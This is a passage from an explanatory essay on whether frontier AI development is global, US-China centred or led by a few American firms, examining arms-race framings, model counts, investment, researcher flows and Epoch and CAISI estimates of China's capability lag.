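# Is AI development global or Western-centred, and what does that mean for an arms race?

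## What would make AI development global, and what would make it an arms race?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising objects in pictures. Companies, universities and governments in many countries work on it, but people disagree about how many of them could build the most capable systems. Since about 2017, politicians, military officials and executives have often described AI as a race between nations, or as an arms race. Critics reply that there is no such race, or that the real contest is between a few companies.

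Whether anyone can usefully slow down depends on how widely AI development is spread. Suppose a government made its AI companies test each new system for an extra six months. If developers in ten other countries were about to reach the same capability, the delay would change who got there first but barely affect when the capability arrived. If only a few firms could reach it, and all of them answered to that government, the delay would apply everywhere. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance's warning that an America that paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", referring to the People's Republic of China. His warning assumes close rivals. Whether he is right depends on how many developers are close behind, and on whether they could keep going without the leader's chips and published ideas.

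### Three pictures of who is competing

*The Algorithms of August* (2018), in Foreign Policy, was an early argument that many countries will compete to develop AI, because it is software with uses in almost every industry. It placed Beijing and Washington ahead, but said that Canada, France, Singapore and others with advanced technology sectors could make large advances or build on other people's. Governments have acted as if this were true. By April 2019 more than a dozen had announced national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), in Foreign Affairs. This view appeals to middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with some capacity to build AI or influence its supply, and it is also useful to anyone who thinks restraint is futile.

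People in Washington usually see AI development as centred on two countries, the United States and China. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google in China, gave this view its best-known form in *AI Superpowers* (2018), which predicted an American and Chinese "duopoly". In *How China’s Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, Chandler (2018) inferred that smaller countries would have to align with one or the other. Security institutes often start from the same two countries. For example, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers on competition "particularly between the United States and China".

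In the remaining picture, a few American firms are racing each other and give China as the reason. Few writers describe all of this picture, but several describe parts of it. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, calls building AI tools largely a business competition among private companies. Axios, in *AI's global race in the dark*, reported in July 2025 that the "beat China" message came largely from inside the industry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". People who want slower development tend to favour this picture. It suits their aims as much as the two-country picture suits a company facing regulation, so it matters to test each against evidence about who builds what.

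"Western" is a poor label here because it groups the United States with Europe, and their roles in AI differ. In 2018 the editor Nathan Gardels asked Lee whether Europe was a technological colony of the Americans. Lee agreed that it was, though he granted Britain and France "large aspirations" and noted Europe's separate approach to privacy law. The remark is old, and Lee was an investor talking mostly about internet platforms, but the difference still matters. A "Western" slowdown could mean Washington restraining the companies that build the leading systems or Brussels regulating products built elsewhere, and these would affect the pace of the field quite differently. The word also leaves out Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues from the perspective of middle powers that the arms-race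 metaphor makes a country's interest in its own AI look like a choice between two camps, in an essay that Computer Weekly reported in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

### Research, frontier models, chips and use

Some of the disagreement arises because people have different parts of AI development in mind. Four parts can spread or concentrate independently.

Research spreads fastest. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. They call AI knowledge "leaky" because it spreads through papers, products that outsiders can study, and researchers who change employers.

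Frontier models, a narrower category, are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This definition is relative, and others exist. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition and groups the candidates by whether they rest on capability compared with other models, risk, the computation used in training, or a mixture of these. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability without a fixed threshold, so the boundary moves as the technology does. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, defines them as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains.

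The choice of definition affects which countries count as being in the race. Under a fixed threshold, the number of countries with a frontier model can only grow as computation gets cheaper. Under a relative definition, a country has to keep up to stay in, and most will drop out even while their models improve. Two people can therefore disagree about whether frontier AI is spreading or concentrated while agreeing on the facts. The relative definition is the useful one for rivalry, because rivals fear being behind. It also makes the lag important, meaning the time a follower takes to match a level of capability the leader has reached. According to Axios, most experts in mid-2025 put the American lead over China at anything from months to a couple of years.

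Chips supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and they are harder to copy than ideas. Arbel and Tokson think most leads in AI are short, but they make an exception for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Leads there have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, huge capital investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. Lewis doubts that this lets anyone block others from developing AI. He argues that a country with weaker chips can use more of them or find workarounds in software. The many-countries picture differs from its rivals in large part over how much those workarounds cost.

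AI use can be global even when AI production is not. Lee told NCUSCR, the National Committee on United States–China Relations, that the United States was stronger in research and China in implementation, so each could claim to lead in something. Open-weight models also let countries use systems they could never afford to train. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a model's weights are the parameters that set the strength of the connections in its neural network, and that training adjusts them. When a developer publishes the trained weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had released.

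### How the race idea took hold

The phrase "AI arms race" began partly as a warning. In a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, prominent AI and robotics researchers asked whether humanity would start a global AI arms race or prevent one.

Two events in 2017 made the phrase common in discussions of nations. On 20 July, China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called AI "a new focus of international competition". According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

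Readers abroad mostly remembered the last date. In the same document, the government admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips, and it presented the plan as a response to the strategies of "the world's major developed countries". The plan covered economic growth, ageing and public services at length, as well as national security. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set targets.

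On 1 September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He was speaking at a televised-style "science lesson" to open the Russian school year (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). He also said that he did not want anyone to hold a monopoly, which the Associated Press reported in *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) but later retellings usually omit. The political scientist Michael Horowitz opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with the "ruler" remark and credited it with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

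Objections to talk of an AI race came almost at once. By November 2017 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had written *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which treats the talk of a race and an actual race as separate hazards. Although Lee talked of superpowers, he told Gardels that an AI arms race would be "a grave mistake" and compared AI to electricity. Justin Sherman, in an essay that HSToday summarised, complained that the label lumps together many different technologies and obscures how far the American and Chinese industries depend on each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) accepted that China's military use of AI was a serious concern, but asked what anyone was racing towards.

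### Competition, races and arms races

Arbel and Tokson distinguish ordinary commercial competition from a race. Companies can compete for customers, staff and investment indefinitely, and the lead may change from month to month. Revenue and market share are reasonable measures of who is doing well. A race in the strict sense has a finish line, and whoever reaches it first keeps something that latecomers cannot get. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used the word in this sense when it compared AI to the space race, in which the goal was a Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such finish line, because capabilities accumulate, others copy them, and the contest goes on.

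The serious candidates for a finish line in an AI race are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary. Rendall and colleagues compare AI with the most competent people, which puts the date later than a comparison with the average person would. Some writers believe that AGI could improve its own successors so quickly that the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage, meaning lasting dominance over all rivals. Arbel and Tokson think that self-improvement would run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, so competitors would catch up once their own systems reached the same stage. Nobody has observed such self-improvement at full strength, so the finish line is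 a forecast, which people can act on whether or not it is correct.

An arms race is different because it involves military power. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works on defence technology, applied a strict test from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Two or more states must increase military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Their foreign and defence policies must be closely linked, and their capabilities roughly comparable. Wallace considered annual growth of 4 to 5 per cent, after inflation, normal; in an arms race, it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

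Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about comparable and entangled powers, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race.

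This test is hard to meet with AI spending. If the Pentagon had doubled that $5 billion in a single year, its total budget would have grown by only an extra 0.7 percentage points, far below Wallace's range. The test also leaves out private companies, which make most of the investment. Scharre thinks this supports his view, since most of the private money does not go into weapons. He is right as long as civilian systems stay civilian. But if a government came to treat a company's general-purpose model as a military asset, it could be arming itself with little of that showing in the defence budget.

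A looser definition of an arms race suits this subject better, as competition in which rival states build up military power in response to each other. Evidence of an arms race would then have to show that states are responding to each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes the same distinction between states that react to each other and states that merely modernise in parallel, and adds that arms races do not reliably cause wars. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but accept that it could include one in military applications.

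None of this settles whether anyone is racing in the sense that worries safety researchers, which is giving up safety or caution to reach a capability before a rival. Two companies can race in this way without any military involvement.

### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the military side of AI better than "arms race" does. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave the idea its classic statement in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that a rival's insecurity harms a state only through what the rival does in response, and may even deter an attack. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. German interest in it grew partly out of fear of French work, and both armies ended up suffering from a weapon that gave neither much advantage.

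Suppose state A builds an AI system to find weaknesses in its own computer networks. The same system could find weaknesses in state B's networks, and B cannot check what A intends. B builds one too, and A takes this as proof that it was right to worry. The table gives made-up scores for how secure each state ends up, with A's score first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
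| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back, but a state that holds back alone does worst, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, holding back is worth 1 + 3*p* to A on average and building is worth 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. Below that, A builds, B does the same for the same reason, and both end up with 2 instead of 4.

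This is why critics worry about race talk. Anything that persuades A that B is already racing lowers *p*. Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk may in this way create the rivalry it is meant to describe, and *Killer Apps* warned in 2019 that the perception of a race would push countries to deploy unsafe systems. The mechanism is plausible, but these are arguments about incentives, and they do not measure how much race talk has changed what any government does.

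A's choice depends on the scores as well as on what it expects B to do. If a lone holdout can catch up quickly, so that its score rises from 1 to 1.5, holding back is A's better choice once the chance that B will also hold back exceeds one in three. But if A thinks that building alone would bring a decisive advantage worth 5, building is its better choice whatever B does, so even a firm assurance that B will hold back gives A no reason to stop.

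## Which countries build the most capable AI models?

Counts of AI projects make the field look geographically widespread because they usually count a small start-up the same as one of Google's laboratories. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, looked for every active project aimed at AGI, defined loosely as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It found 72 projects in 37 countries.

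Almost half of the projects were based in the United States, and only five in China. Twenty were multinational, so the total of 37 countries probably includes some where a project only had staff or a partner. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest.

Staff numbers in 2020 were a poor guide to which projects would later produce notable AI models. The four projects with the most staff were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, Switzerland. Neither Swiss project is among the 20 organisations that Stanford University lists as the main sources of notable AI models in 2025. The survey also relied on public information and searches mainly in English, so it was more likely to miss projects in China than in Britain. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore treated their count of 72 projects as a minimum.

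### Notable models and frontier models

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of the total. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Anthropic 7, so three American companies account for 38 of the 95 models on the list. Alibaba, the leading Chinese company, released 11.

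The compilers of the "notable" list hand-pick models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. A model can qualify without being among the most capable, and the list is incomplete.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the list, also scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The American lead is clearer on this index than in the count of notable models, which is 50 to 30. The table gives some scores from late in that period.

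| Model | Country of developer | Released | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | United States and United Kingdom | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | United States | December 2025 | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | September 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral AI) | France | May 2025 | 134.9 | 124.9–136.5 |
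| GPT-4 (OpenAI), for comparison | United States | March 2023 | 125.8 | 118.6–130.4 |

The ranges are wide enough that models with neighbouring scores may not really differ, but the gap between the American models and the French one is much larger than those ranges.

On some tasks the American lead has since disappeared. *All evaluations*, a set of results from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes a test that compares the documents and other work that models produce. It rates each model using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder has 1857, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way. Even if the ten-point gap between Claude and Kimi is real, on the usual Elo scale it means Claude would win about 51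 comparisons in 100. The three models are tied on this kind of work, but a model can match the leaders here and still trail them in mathematics or programming.

The two countries also differ in how many leading developers they have. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul writes that dozens of companies in China build competitive models, including the consumer products maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, and concludes that China would stay in contention if one or two failed. That seems right, although the article is a commentary and "competitive" is a loose standard. Having so many developers helps China keep second place, but none of these companies had taken first place on Epoch's index. Meta's rating also suggests that Gul's list of American leaders is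 too short for some tasks.

### Is Google DeepMind British?

Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, so sources differ on which country it belongs to. Stanford HAI lists its work under Google when counting by organisation, and uses the location of the authors' institutions when counting by country. Google had 12 notable models in 2025 and Britain had one, so at most one of Google's models can have been credited to Britain. Epoch AI lists the laboratory under both Britain and the United States.

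Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the table above, and its developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in Britain but an American owner. If we classify DeepMind by its owner, every frontier model has been American, but if we classify it by its headquarters, Britain had the most capable model in the world in November 2025.

Britain clearly has people who can do frontier research, so London counts as one of the places where the skills are. But ownership matters more than location in determining which government could stop the next model. Britain could regulate DeepMind's staff and offices, and Google's sales to British customers, but Google could move much of the work elsewhere. The US government has authority over the parent company. In judging whether an American slowdown would work, DeepMind is therefore best treated as an American developer over which Britain has some influence.

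### Money

Investment is much more concentrated than the production of notable models. Stanford HAI estimates that private investment in AI companies in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round, more than three times the Chinese total. Britain came third with $5.9 billion. It had slightly more newly funded AI companies than China, 172 to 161, but the United States had 1,953.

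These figures cover venture capital and similar deals. They exclude what established companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue, as well as Chinese state money. The Chinese state sets up government guidance funds to earn a return while serving official priorities. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies, out of $912 billion across all industries.

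From 2013 to 2025, private investors put $757.3 billion into American AI companies and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly six to one. Adding all of the guidance-fund money to the Chinese side reduces the ratio to about 2.4 to 1. This is only a rough estimate, because the periods do not match and some deals may appear in both sets of figures. It also doesn't measure how well either country spent the money. The United States leads on both calculations, but the popular figure of 23 to 1 greatly overstates its advantage in total funding.

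### What middle powers have built

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* calls AI "a global phenomenon" and names the United States and China as the two leading hubs. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a talk on the company's main index, also describes those two countries as dominant, with notable contributions from France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

The next table shows three of Stanford HAI's measures. The count of authors and inventors covers people outside China who have produced AI research, data or models.

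| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2013–25 ($ billion) | AI authors and inventors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 757.3 | 220,520 |
| China | 30 | 131.8 | not covered |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 34.1 | 34,370 |
| Canada | 1 | 19.6 | 31,450 |
| France | 1 | 15.6 | 18,820 |
| India | none listed | 15.4 | 50,460 |
| South Korea | 5 | 10.8 | 5,960 |
| Japan | none listed | 7.0 | 6,280 |
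| United Arab Emirates | none listed | 4.2 | 3,090 |

Neither the number of researchers nor the amount of private investment predicts which middle powers produce notable models. India has more than eight times as many authors and inventors as South Korea and has attracted more private investment, but has no model on the list. One Korean organisation, LG AI Research, released four. It belongs to an industrial conglomerate, which can fund research with money that isn't counted in start-up funding figures. A country's place on the list can therefore depend on a single company.

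A country on the list can still be some way behind the frontier. France's Mistral Medium 3 scored about the same on Epoch's index as the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released seven months earlier. By then, other American models were well ahead, including OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and scored 146.8. Mistral has since released Mistral Large 4, the company's top model on Artificial Analysis' comparison page, *Mistral*.

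A national model may also depend heavily on another country's work. A developer can train a model from scratch, which requires the data, compute and skill for every stage, or it can start from weights that an American or Chinese company has published and train them further, for example on a local language. The second method costs far less and may give local users exactly what they need. However, most of the resulting model's ability comes from the original, and the next large improvement may have to wait until the foreign company publishes again. A country that can only adapt models would struggle to continue alone if the leaders stopped, even if its current models score well.

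### Papers and patents

Research is spread more widely than model-building. China produced 17.8 per cent of English-language AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, followed by Europe with 11.1 per cent, India with 7.6 and the United States with 7.3. The database listed no country for another 39.3 per cent, so the ranking is uncertain. China also led in citations, with 20.6 per cent, ahead of Europe with 19.5 and the United States with 12.6.

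Countries rank slightly differently when measured by their most-cited papers. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2021, 64 had an author at an American institution and 33 had one in China. For 2024 the figures were 46 and 41. Hong Kong, which the Index counts separately, had 15 and Australia had 14. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each, so these numbers add up to more than 100.

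Published papers are becoming a weaker guide to who can build frontier models. Industry contributed to 17 of the top 100 papers in 2021 but only six in 2024, even as companies came to produce nearly all notable models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. Arbel and Tokson's argument that AI knowledge leaks through papers was stronger when the leading companies published more. A country can lead in published AI research and still lack the methods behind the most capable models.

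Patent counts are even more lopsided, with China accounting for 74.2 per cent of AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12.1 per cent. But American patents received 51.9 per cent of the citations that later patents made to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, against 29.8 per cent for Chinese patents. About 44 per cent of Chinese AI patents received no citations, compared with 19 per cent of American ones. Both measures have problems, because countries apply different standards when they grant patents, inventors tend to cite others from their own country, and researchers dispute whether citations track technological importance. The patent figures show a great deal of Chinese activity but not which country is ahead.

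### Where AI researchers come from and where they work

The American lead depends heavily on people born elsewhere, many of them in China. For an earlier study, the Paulson Institute took a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and traced their 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough sign of origin. By that measure, 29 per cent were of Chinese origin and 20 per cent of American origin. Yet 59 per cent of all the authors worked or studied at American institutions and only 11 per cent at Chinese ones.

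Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced the 100 people in the sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Despite years of visa restrictions and suspicion of espionage, this is close to the historical pattern, in which about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed.

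The ten who left for China had a lot of influence for such a small group. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at technology giants and two founded companies. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, including the one that matched Claude on office work.

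The study followed people who had settled in the United States by 2019, so it doesn't show whether younger researchers still want to come. There are signs that fewer do. When the Paulson Institute repeated its survey with NeurIPS 2022, nearly half of the authors were of Chinese origin. Chinese institutions' share had more than doubled to 28 per cent, while the American share had fallen from 59 to 42 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that more of the best Chinese researchers now stay in China.

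Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States from all countries fell even more steeply, by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025. About half of that fall came in the last year. More people still arrived than left in 2025, but the net gain was less than a tenth of its 2022 peak. The data do not cover talent inside China, so they miss part of the flow that matters most here.

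If these trends continue, China's share of frontier research should grow even if no researchers now in America leave. The effect would be gradual, since experienced researchers are already in place, and a developer needs more than talent. Still, American immigration policy may affect where the next company like Moonshot AI appears more than any US policy on published research.

### Who uses the models

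The United States builds the most capable AI models, but other countries have higher rates of AI use. According to Stanford HAI, 28.3 per cent of people in the United States use generative AI, which places the country 24th in the world. The figure is 61 per cent in Singapore and 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Adoption generally rises with national income, but it is higher in these two countries than their incomes would predict.

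Developers made 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 available through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. The developer or its government can cut these customers off. Users of an open-weight model are more independent because they can run their own copy.

Chinese companies have become major suppliers of open-weight models. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many American start-ups now build on Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, often because they offer better performance for the price than closed American models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models, Xiaomi's MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of all text processed within 12 months of their release, according to Gul. This shows real demand but probably overstates Chinese companies' share of all AI use, because OpenRouter's figures exclude usage that businesses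 buy directly from OpenAI or Google.

Derivative models make the spread harder to measure. Anyone can download a Qwen model, train it further and publish the result under another name. Stanford HAI found that American developers have lost download share since 2023 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, largely to uploaders with no stated affiliation. A count by uploader would record a Brazilian student's version of Qwen as Brazilian or unaffiliated, although Alibaba did most of the work. It would also leave out DeepSeek's use of Meta's Llama, mentioned earlier.

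Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so existing copies would stay in use even if frontier development slowed. Future supply is less certain because companies can stop publishing weights, which would leave countries that rely on them with the last version they had downloaded. Alibaba made Qwen3-Max available only through an API, although an open-weight Qwen model released two months earlier had almost exactly the same score on Epoch's index.

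### How the three pictures fare

The evidence best fits the view that a few American firms build the frontier models, provided that DeepMind counts as American. It does not show whether those firms are using China as an excuse to hurry.

The view that the United States and China lead AI development is more accurate if leading means being within a year of the best model rather than having it. China has many developers at that level, and no middle power matches China in notable models, money or highly cited research. Published research, researchers' origins and the use of AI are spread across many countries, but the development of the most capable models is not.

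The argument that American restraint would be futile depends on whether Chinese companies could keep advancing without American models to learn from. The existence of AGI projects in 37 countries does not support it, because most of those countries show no sign of being able to take over the lead.

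## How far behind the United States is China?

On 1 May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Eleven weeks later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had "reset the AI race overnight".

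The two reports covered different models and used different tests, so the gap between their estimates doesn't mean China gained eight months in eleven weeks. Even for Kimi K3 alone, the lag on its release day was about five weeks on one index and more than four months on another. The size of the lead matters for anyone considering a slowdown, because five weeks would leave American developers almost no time for caution, while eight months would leave some.

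### Epoch's index and the seven-month average

The seven-month average comes from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which often has to compare AI models tested on different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Epoch fits a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Suppose models A and B were both tested on a mathematics benchmark, and B and C on a programming benchmark. B's two results show which benchmark is harder, so Epoch can place A and C on the same scale without a shared benchmark. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

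To turn scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since that date. From 2023 to late 2025 it varied between four and 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

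The lag varies a lot around its average. It grows by a day for every day without a new Chinese record, then shrinks by several months with a single strong Chinese release. The table shows the results of applying the same rule to the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Score | First American model more than one point better | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
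| 1 February | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 5.8 |
| 24 April | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 5.2 |
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (11 December 2025) | 7.1 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 4.4 |
| 1 September | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 5.9 |

China's lag behind the United States was seven months on 15 July and just over four months a day later. By September it had grown back to nearly six months because no Chinese developer had beaten Kimi K3 in the meantime.

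The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The lag on 16 July would have been a little under three months if its true score were at the top of that range, and a little over five months if it were at the bottom.

The measured lag is probably too short for two other reasons. First, nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight. Epoch AI points out in a separate analysis that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests. Second, Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and it notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. The measured lead therefore leaves out unreleased American models.

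### CAISI's eight months

CAISI runs its own tests instead of collecting published scores. It combines them with a method called item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which students answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

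A model therefore solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, weighting five subjects equally: hacking and computer security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the capabilities to an Elo-style scale, on which a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten.

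On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek had reported results that put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows where the disagreement comes from. It gives the percentage of tasks that three of the models solved in six of CAISI's nine tests.

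| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (private) | rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
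| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |

American and Chinese models are nearly level in mathematics and science but far apart in hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles. This is partly because the mathematics tests have become too easy. When every model scores about 95 per cent, a test can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. Someone who looked mainly at those tests would conclude that the gap had closed.

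This pattern was already visible in late 2025, when CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model beat GPT-5 by 93 per cent to 92 on one mathematics test, but solved only 40 per cent of the tasks in a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-5.

### The critics of CAISI

Some critics object to the private tests. *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (takoekino.pro, 2026), a Russian-language article on the response to the evaluation, argues that nobody can reproduce CAISI's results because two of the nine tests are private, and says the gap is widest on those two. It quotes a pseudonymous developer who denies that there is any gap.

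The complaint about reproducibility is fair, but the claim about where the gap is widest is wrong. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 39 percentage points on the hacking challenges, which CAISI describes as public, compared with 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. Private tests also have an advantage, because developers cannot train their models on the questions. CAISI says it chose its tests before it saw the results.

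The article also criticises a "cost filter", which removed every American model except the small GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI used that filter only to compare prices, so it did not affect the eight-month estimate. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven tests in the price comparison.

Others distrust CAISI because it is part of the US government. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with the roughly constant gap on Artificial Analysis's index. There are grounds for suspicion, since NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, describes the centre as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

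Epoch is not part of the government, so its scores can be used to check CAISI's placement of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch's September table gives the model 149.2 points and GPT-5 150.0, a tie under Epoch's one-point rule. CAISI therefore seems to have placed the model correctly.

However, DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag may overstate China's. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but it may not have evaluated the best one. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro, and Epoch scores Kimi K2.6 nearly two points higher, although the ranges overlap. By Epoch's rule, China was about five months behind that week.

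CAISI's next evaluation, like its evaluation of DeepSeek, showed a much larger lag than the tests the developer had chosen. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the Chinese company's new model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old at the time. On PortBench, though, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 per cent.

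### Hacking ability

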